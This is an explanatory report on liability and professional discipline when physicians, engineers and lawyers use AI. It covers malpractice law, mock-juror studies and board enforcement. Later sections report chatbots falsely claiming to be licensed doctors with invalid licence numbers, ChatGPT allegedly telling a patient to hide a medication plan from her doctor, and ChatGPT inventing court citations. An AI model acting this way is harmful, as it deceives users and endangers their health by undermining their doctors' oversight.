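A physician is liable only when she gives an unusual treatment and it injures the patient, regardless of what the AI advised. If she injures a patient by ordering 50 milligrams instead of 5, she is liable whether the dose came from the software or from her own mistake.

Malpractice law rewards customary care even when the AI's recommendation is better. Suppose an AI recommends an unusual dose for 100 patients. That dose is right for 80 of them, the standard dose is right for the other 20, and every patient who gets the wrong dose is injured. A physician who always follows the AI injures 20 patients and may be liable to all of them, while one who gives everyone the standard dose injures 80 and is probably liable to none. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*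 quotes Price and colleagues' conclusion that the legally safest way to use AI is "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes".

The table leaves out choices between two standard treatments, such as the two blood pressure drugs discussed earlier, where either choice meets the standard of care.

### When using AI becomes customary

If enough physicians come to rely on an AI tool, two of the results could reverse. A physician who followed unusual advice that turned out wrong could defend herself by showing that competent colleagues follow the tool too. She might not need to show that most of them do, because many states protect a practice that a "respectable minority" of physicians accept. A physician who rejected unusual advice that turned out right could become liable, but probably only once the older treatment had lost even minority support. According to HealthExec,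 Price and colleagues expected the new defence to arrive "well before" the new liability. In the years between, physicians would be fairly safe from liability whether they followed or rejected the tool's unusual advice.

Professional custom might also require doctors to consult an AI without requiring them to agree with it. If every radiologist in a specialty runs the AI and reviews what it flags, competent practice includes that review, even if they dismiss most of the flags. A radiologist who switched the software off could then be negligent. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes a similar emerging argument that a physician could be negligent for not using a highly accurate tool that would have prevented the error.

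Customary practice may be losing some of its authority. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes "restatements" of the law that courts often follow. Practical Neurology's *Updated Medical Malpractice Legal Standards Detailed in New Report* (2025) says the institute approved one on medical malpractice on 21 May 2024. The restatement defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* explains that customary practice informs this standard but does not determine it. A jury may override custom, according to epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025).

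A patient whose physician rejected good advice from an AI and gave the standard dose could use the restatement to argue that custom had fallen behind the evidence. A physician who followed the unusual advice could make the same argument in her defence. Both would need evidence that the tool works, which many tools lack. The restatement also has no force in a state until its courts or legislature adopt it, and a standard based on what similar providers consider competent will still usually match what they do.

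### What mock jurors think

Price and colleagues predict what the law should do with an injured patient's claim, but laypeople often decide such claims. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 to test how laypeople judge physicians who use AI. Each participant read about a patient with ovarian cancer and an AI that recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 milligrams, or an unusual one, 4,500 milligrams. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

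Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American adults, and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint. The table groups the average ratings by the treatment the physician gave. A higher rating means less risk of liability.

| Dose given | AI had recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
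|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | The unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | The same | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | The standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints one of the German physicians' averages as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

Under the 2019 analysis, only the dose should matter, but the Americans surveyed gave more weight to whether the physician's choice matched the AI's recommendation. In 2020, matching the recommendation raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the physician gave, while choosing the standard dose raised it by 0.68. In 2023, the figures were 0.42 and 0.29. Matching the AI's recommendation still had the larger effect, but that effect had shrunk by about two-thirds. The two surveys worded their question differently, which may explain part of the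 change.

Americans in 2023 rated a physician who received unusual advice about the same for accepting it as for rejecting it. The German physicians were more lenient overall and considered following unusual advice as reasonable as following standard advice. If court-appointed experts think the same way, a German physician who trusts a hospital's AI may be safer than the 2019 table suggests for an American one. But these physicians were volunteers from four academic hospitals, and few may have served as court experts.

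The ratings are also limited evidence of how a jury would decide, because the participants heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case with other jurors. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the people who completed their survey, mostly for failing questions about the scenario, though they report that including everyone gave similar results.

### Missing what the AI flagged

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested a situation that is already common in radiology. Their mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage, or a lung cancer, which killed the patient. The versions differed in whether an AI had read the scan and what it had found. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives these shares of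 jurors who sided with the patient:

| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It missed the problem too, and how often its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It flagged the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When the AI flagged the problem, the radiologist did about 17 percentage points worse in the first case and 13 or 14 points worse in the second than with no AI. When the AI missed the problem too, she did 6 and 2 points better, differences that could be due to chance. A hospital that installs such a tool may therefore increase its radiologists' legal risk when they disagree with it, without clearly reducing that risk when they agree.

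The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable, because a radiologist who dismisses a specific warning had a better chance of finding the bleed than one who received no warning. But a trial concerns the one flag that turned out to be right, and jurors don't see the false ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of those and one in ten of the other 980. Then 98 of its 116 flags are false, so a radiologist who dismisses a flag is usually right. Jurors may still hear this as an excuse when the plaintiff is seriously injured.

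Knowing an AI's error rates made jurors "more radiologist friendly", Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). A defence lawyer would therefore want the tool's false-alarm rate, preferably measured at the hospital concerned.

Reading the scan twice also seems to lower a radiologist's risk of being found liable. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in her duty when she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. That fell to 53% when she read it both before and after seeing the flag. She missed the bleed in both versions, so the second reading helped her defense but not the patient. Reading twice also takes time, and experiments have given mixed results on whether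 committing to an answer before seeing the AI's prevents mistakes.

### Does the law push physicians to agree?

The law and the mock jurors both favour accepting an AI's advice when it is standard care. When the advice is unusual, traditional malpractice law favours rejecting it, while the mock jurors are close to neutral or slightly favour accepting it.

Radiologists are under pressure to take every AI flag on a scan seriously. A radiologist who dismisses a flag risks a lawsuit if she is wrong. She risks much less by ordering another scan, even an unnecessary one, or by investigating further after the AI gives an all-clear. In the example above, a radiologist who followed up every flag would send 98 healthy people for more tests. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports Bernstein's warning that this kind of defensive medicine could bring extra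 scans, higher costs and anxious patients.

The boards' documentation duties add to the pressure, because FSMB expects a physician who departs from the AI's recommendation to record why. But the record can also protect her. If a radiologist notes that the AI had marked an old scar, visible on last year's scan, her expert witness has a specific reason to defend. Without a note, she will have to reconstruct her reasons years later, when everyone knows the patient was bleeding. FSMB also expects physicians to record why they agree with the AI, but malpractice law does little to reinforce that duty in the cases most likely to arise, since a physician who follows standard advice is usually safe whether or not she thought about it.

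On 9 November 2026, the AMA's delegates adopted a policy seeking laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such a law might do little for the radiologist, because the patient would sue her for missing the bleed and use the flag only as evidence. To help her, the law would have to keep the flag from the jury or limit what jurors may infer from it, but that would also protect a radiologist who never opened the flag. Letting jurors hear the tool's error rates seems a better remedy, and some of the experimental evidence supports it.

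### Suing the software maker

The learned intermediary doctrine lets a drug company warn the prescribing physician instead of the patient, because the physician can weigh the warning against what she knows about the patient. If the company warned the physician properly and she prescribed carelessly, the patient's claim is against her. A maker of clinical AI could try the same defence by showing that it had told physicians how often the tool fails and for which patients.

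This defence applies to claims about missing warnings, not defective design. A general notice that AI can make mistakes is probably not an adequate warning about a tool that confuses 5 milligrams with 50. The defence also makes less sense if the physician has 24 seconds for each recommendation. It doesn't work without an intermediary, as in the later phases of Utah's pilot, when no physician would see most renewals before the patient took the drug.

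Under the learned intermediary doctrine, courts in most states have held that a pharmacist who correctly fills a valid prescription has no general duty to warn the patient about side effects, because that is the prescriber's job. Pharmacists can still be liable for dispensing the wrong drug and, in some states, for failing to warn when they know a drug is dangerous for a particular patient. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy that knew of a customer's allergies, and knew the drug was dangerous for people with them, had to warn her or her physician. AI could extend this duty considerably, because a pharmacy whose software has flagged an interaction would struggle to claim that it didn't know of the danger.

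Product liability appeals to patients because they need not prove that the maker was careless, only that a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings injured them. American courts have mostly been reluctant to apply it to health care software, which they have tended to see as a service or as advice that a physician is free to reject. The more firmly the law gives physicians the final say, the more easily a software maker can argue that its product only gave advice.

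Patients who get past that obstacle face others. An error doesn't by itself prove a defect, since even a good diagnostic tool is sometimes wrong. Glenn Cohen, who co-wrote the 2019 analysis, told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to learn how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design and prove that the AI caused the harm. The hospital and the maker may also blame each other, or have a contract that shifts liability between them.

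Federal device law can block some claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, protects a manufacturer from most state-law claims about a device's safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had largely denied that protection for a device that the FDA cleared because it was similar to one already on the market. Most AI devices reach the market by this easier route, so their makers can still be sued. The law is less clear for De Novo classification, a third route for novel devices of low or moderate risk. Medical Economics (2025) cites *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), in which a Louisiana court considered whether De Novo authorisation blocks injury claims, though the case did not directly involve AI.

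The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, and therefore AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Tools already on the market by then generally stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Under the directive, courts can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. The maker stays responsible for defects that its own updates introduce. A physician's carelessness is still a matter for national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to ease fault-based claims over AI but withdrew it in 2025.

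### Suing the employer

An employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. A patient who receives the tenfold overdose can therefore generally sue the hospital over the nurse's mistake, and over the physician's if the hospital employs her. Many physicians in American hospitals are independent contractors, but the hospital may still be liable for their negligence if it presented them as its own staff and the patient reasonably relied on that.

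Claims of this kind require a negligent individual. If a hospital gives one physician two hours to review 300 recommendations, a jury might sympathise with her and blame the quota, so a claim that the hospital itself was negligent fits better. Medical Economics lists validating tools, training staff and auditing results among the duties a hospital can breach.

It is uncertain how far courts will take these duties. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico case about defective jaw implants, the appeal court refused to make the hospital strictly liable for a product the surgeon had chosen. It left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implants. The judges worried that such a duty might raise costs without making patients safer if hospitals only repeated the FDA's work. That concern is weaker for decision-support software that the FDA never reviewed, because the hospital's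 own test may be the only independent one. By contrast, US courts mostly refuse to hear educational malpractice claims against state schools.

### Suing an engineer over a sealed design

A client who sues over a sealed design also has to prove negligence, usually with testimony from another engineer. The seal makes it hard for an engineer to deny responsibility for work the AI did, but courts don't treat it as a guarantee. In *City of Mounds View v. Walijarvi* (1978), Minnesota's Supreme Court declined to hold architects to a guarantee of perfect results, reasoning that members of professions such as architecture, engineering and medicine can promise only reasonable skill.

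The floor beam that sagged 35 millimetres when the limit was 17 would be an easy case. Any engineer testifying as an expert could repeat the calculation in front of the jury and say that competent engineers always check sag. Blaming the AI for choosing the beam would not help the defendant. Deciding who can sue might be harder. Many states limit claims for purely financial losses to people who have a contract with the engineer. If the floor cracked but nobody was hurt, the original client could sue under its contract, but a later buyer of the building might have no claim.

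The engineer could try to recover the money from the software company, but its licence terms would probably prevent this. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company blamed faulty estimating software for a bid that was $1.95 million too low. Washington's Supreme Court enforced a licence term that limited the software company's liability to the price of the licence. Physicians may find similar terms in their hospitals' contracts.

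### The cases so far

Very few court decisions involve AI directly. Stanford HAI's *Liability Risk Healthcare AI* (2024) described the case law on physical injuries from AI or other software as sparse. It analysed 51 cases, including ones about software that manages care, that physicians consult or that is embedded in devices. In September 2026, Tacconelli and colleagues still cited the lack of real negligence cases as a reason for using simulations. In November 2026, Bettelheim reported that experts saw few established precedents for how AI might change malpractice liability in a field like radiology.

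Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Medical AI Reaches Court, Who Is Responsible for the Error?* describes lawsuits over TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the system. Two patients had a carotid artery injury and a stroke, and one of them alleges that TruDi gave the surgeon inaccurate information about the instruments' position. Acclarent's owner says no evidence links the AI to the injuries. On 21 September 2026, a Texas appeal court rejected the company's petition over the disclosure of redacted passages in the case documents. The court did not decide whether TruDi had caused any injury.

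The other ruling, from a federal court in Minnesota on 9 March, required UnitedHealth to hand over some documents about an algorithm called nH Predict. Patients' families say the insurer used it to stop paying for care that was still necessary, but the court has not decided whether that is true. In both cases a company holds the information that patients need, as Cohen had warned, and the judges were willing to let patients see some of it.

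Patients have also started to sue over chatbots they used without a professional. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, is suing OpenAI for negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine, according to Entrepreneur's *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI*. He alleges that ChatGPT described his dizzy spells as not dangerous, and he later went to hospital with a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. OpenAI says the chatbot isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. *Don't Tell the Doctor* (Gueta, 2026), published by the Israeli news site Ynet, reports another case, in which the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle allege that she died after following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy medicine.

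OpenAI can't easily use the learned intermediary defence in either case. Winters says that ChatGPT stopped recommending that he see a doctor, and the engineer's parents say that it told her to hide the plan from her doctor.

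## Does the threat of discipline make professionals check?

Licensees can be disciplined as well as sued, and the rules that give them the final say over AI are based on the assumption that the threat of discipline makes them check more carefully. Whether it does depends on how accountability changes how people treat a machine's advice, and on whether boards can catch licensees who approve that advice without reading it.

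### Accountability in the laboratory

Much of the evidence comes from simulated flying. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes 80 students who tracked a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to act. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not.

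Nobody in that study had to answer for the errors. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability would reduce them. Students who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. Making students answer for other parts of the task, such as how well they tracked the target, did not have the same effect. So a hospital that questions physicians only about how quickly they work through their lists shouldn't expect better checking.

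The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios that invited both kinds of error, and imposing accountability demands had no significant effect on their performance. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), by the same team, reported that pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. But a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments, without one causing the other. Pilots can also already lose their licences, so another reminder that they are accountable may add little, and the same could be true of physicians.

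*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) tested 52 students on a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published tests of accountability with automation, the 2000 study and Shah and Bliss's. In earlier accountability research, the experimenter had been present as an authority figure, and nobody knew how long the effect lasted. Wilkins asked 40 people to play a game with a computer partner and told half of them to expect an interview afterwards. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), which apparently describes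 the same experiment, reports that people who expected to justify their strategy shared more resources and took longer. That suggests they made more effort, but sharing resources is a different task from catching a wrong dose.

No one seems to have directly repeated the 2000 experiment with current AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect automation bias. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Accountability would have to outweigh that effort to get people to correct the AI.

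The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks like those in their own work. It was more evident among online workers, who gain by finishing quickly, and the survey suggests that their lack of incentive to review the AI explains much of the difference. If so, people with a licence at stake should do better. But experts also know more than online workers, which could explain some of the difference, and the physicians in the trials with planted errors still did worse when the advice was wrong. Those trials can't settle the question either, because nobody's licence was at risk.

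Accountability can also lead people to agree without checking. Wilkins summarises research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their view to someone who disagreed either thought about it in a more complex way or changed it. A radiologist worried about a lawsuit might likewise follow an AI's flag without looking at the scan any more closely.

### A remote threat

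A physician who signs an AI recommendation without reading it will probably never hear about it again, unlike a student in an experiment, who expects to explain herself soon after the task.

Suppose 1% of the recommendations she signs unread are wrong, and one in ten of those errors causes noticeable harm. One harmed patient in 20 complains, and the board proves a failure to check in one complaint in five. The chance that a given unread approval leads to a sanction is:

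0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

A physician who signs ten recommendations unread on each of 220 working days a year could expect one sanction in about 45 years. If her hospital's quota is so high that she signs 240 unread each day, she could expect one about every two years. The real figures could be very different, but the pattern is awkward for the boards because the threat is small for a physician who has time to check and chooses not to, and much greater for one who has no time to check more.

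A hospital would come much closer to the conditions in which accountability worked if it asked each physician to explain five randomly chosen approvals a week. Physicians would know in advance that they would be questioned about their decisions, not their speed.

### How a board could prove that nobody checked

A board can't observe whether a physician thought about a recommendation, so it has to infer this from the evidence she left. In North Carolina, the board only has to show that she more likely than not failed to check.

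A note in the patient's record that gives a reason specific to that patient, such as poor kidney function, suggests that the physician considered the dose. A missing reason suggests that she didn't, though busy physicians also leave out reasons they had. This evidence is weaker if AI writes the notes, because it can supply a convincing reason for a decision the physician never considered. The board would then want the AI's draft and the log of her changes to it.

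If a physician approves an order after two seconds when the relevant results take a minute to read, she will have trouble claiming that she read them. She may have seen them earlier or on another screen, so the investigator needs the log for the whole patient record. A long review time is weaker evidence, since an order can stay open while the physician answers the phone.

Suppose a physician approved 1,000 recommendations without changing any. If a careful reviewer would change 65% of the wrong ones, the chance that such a reviewer would change none of the 1,000 is (1 − 0.65*e*)¹⁰⁰⁰, where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong.

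| AI's error rate | Changes expected from a careful reviewer | Chance that she makes none |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13 | About 2 in a million |
| 0.5% | 3 | 4% |
| 0.1% | Fewer than 1 | 52% |

The board needs to know the tool's error rate before it treats an unedited list as a sign that the professional didn't check. The list is strong evidence of that if the tool is often wrong, but almost no evidence if the tool is excellent.

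An investigator can ask the licensee to explain why the answer was right and what would have changed it. North Carolina's engineering board already expects engineers to be able to answer questions about their decisions. But a licensee has months to prepare for a hearing, so a good explanation then doesn't show that she had one when she signed. If she can't explain the work even after preparing, that is much stronger evidence that she couldn't at the time.

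Boards can also discipline licensees without deciding what they were thinking. *Engineering Ethics in Practice* (Ellis, 2025), a review by a seller of engineering courses, counts 144 disciplinary actions against New York engineers from 2016 to 2025 and classes 23 as professional negligence, including failures to review plans. In 2024 an engineer who had filed 31 forms containing materially wrong statements received a six-month suspension, two years' probation and a $2,500 fine. In 2025 another received a stayed suspension, two years' probation and a $4,000 fine for not keeping drafts or working copies of sealed drawings.

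The 2025 case is the more useful precedent for AI. The missing drafts were themselves the violation, so the state did not have to show that the engineer had failed to think about the design. North Carolina recommends keeping an AI's inputs and outputs. If a board made that a requirement, it could likewise discipline professionals for missing records.

Checking the output may not protect a licensee if the check was only a formality. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) warns companies that human review may not protect them if it is nominal, comes too late or can't change the recommendation.

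### The question from Arizona

In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's engineering board, proposed that complaint investigators ask whether AI was "the right tool, used the right way, under appropriate professional oversight", rather than whether the licensee used AI. They should also ask whether the licensee accepted full responsibility for the output. This is her opinion, not NCEES policy.

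Her question is useful because it separates choosing a tool from checking its output. Suppose an engineer uses software trained on steel frames to design a timber one, then spends a week reviewing the result. That engineer has supervised the work but chosen the wrong tool. Another engineer might choose suitable software, give it the wrong soil data and skim the answer. A board that asked only whether each had reviewed the output would miss the first engineer's mistake.

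The oversight part of the test still needs evidence such as logs and drafts. Accepting responsibility adds little, because every engineer who seals a drawing does that, even one who never opened the drawing. The test is also better suited to engineers who choose their own software than to physicians whose hospital chose it for them.

### How many licensees have boards disciplined?

It is unclear how many physicians, pharmacists and engineers have been disciplined by their boards over their use of AI. Cornett names none. The enforcement incidents that Holland & Knight describes involve companies and their chatbots, not licensees who failed to check. Neither article was meant to list every board order, so there may be cases that neither mentions.

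Such cases may also be hard to identify in board statistics. Ellis's categories include negligence, dishonesty and unprofessional practice but not AI, so an engineer who sealed a chatbot's plans without reading them would probably be counted under negligence. Finding the case would require reading the disciplinary orders, and some of those may not mention the software.

Discipline deters only people who have heard of it, so it makes little difference to a licensee whether cases are absent or just hard to find. No well-known case yet shows physicians what happens to a colleague who approves AI recommendations without reading them.

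### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

The best-known board action over AI is against a company, Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. Users of the service talk to chatbot characters, often created by other users. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator for the department opened a free account in Harrisburg and searched for "psychiatry". He chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with it about 45,500 times by 17 April.

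The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years' practice and registration in Britain. It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a licence number that was not valid for practising medicine there.

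The State Board of Medicine filed its petition in the Commonwealth Court on 1 May 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported it four days later. The board argues that the company itself practises medicine unlawfully by letting a character present itself to the public as a licensed doctor. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act lets the board ask a court to stop unlicensed practice without showing that anyone was injured. Governor Shapiro's administration announced that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues.

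Character.AI responds that its characters are fictional and carry disclaimers, as Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* reports. The court may have to decide whether a disclaimer on the page outweighs a character's insistence that it is a real doctor, with a licence number offered as proof. The suit was still pending on 18 August, according to *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026).

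Holland & Knight call this the first enforcement action by a state medical board to allege that a chatbot practised medicine without authorisation. The case doesn't test whether discipline makes professionals check, because no physician reviewed Emilie's messages or had a duty to. The board had no review failure to prove and no licence to suspend. Its main evidence is the conversation, which its investigator started and could save.

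The case shows that a medical board can take action against a software company when the software appears to act as the practitioner. This is much harder when the software recommends a dose to a physician, because the physician, who is licensed, makes the decision.

Pennsylvania could still bring cases about licensees. Its 12-member AI task force is also examining whether they use AI companion technologies inappropriately.

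A month after the suit, other chatbots were still making similar claims. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose*, reports that bots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI each gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when a reporter asked. But companies had had little time to change their products, and the state had not yet won anything.

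### Why lawyers get caught

Lawyers have a much more visible record. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by them after the other side couldn't find them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He didn't object to lawyers using AI but expected them to make sure their filings were accurate.

Lawyers can also lose their licences over such conduct. In November 2023, Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days, for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up and falsely blaming an intern for them. The lie probably made his penalty heavier.

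The number of known cases did not fall after these sanctions made the news. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a public database of the cases, had recorded about 500 by November 2025, many from people who had no lawyer. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case because of invented citations and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that there would be fewer such incidents if fines and embarrassment were enough of a deterrent.

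She may be right, but a rising count doesn't prove it. Lawyers were using AI more, and judges and opponents had learned to look for its mistakes. If filings written with AI grew tenfold while those with invented citations grew fivefold, the share with invented citations would have halved. Sanctions could have made many lawyers more careful without reducing the total.

The lawyers' experience is still discouraging for medical boards, because invented citations are among the easiest professional mistakes to detect. Opposing counsel has a reason to look up every case, a search takes minutes, and whether a decision exists is not a matter of professional opinion. The brief also stays on file with the lawyer's name on it.

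An AI diagnosis that a physician accepts without checking has none of these features. Nobody is paid to challenge it at the time, and the patient may recover even if it is wrong. If it does harm, the physician can often argue that a careful colleague might have made the same mistake. If the AI was right, the record looks the same as if the physician had thought it through. Courts also usually miss a lawyer who copies a real and relevant case from a chatbot without reading it.
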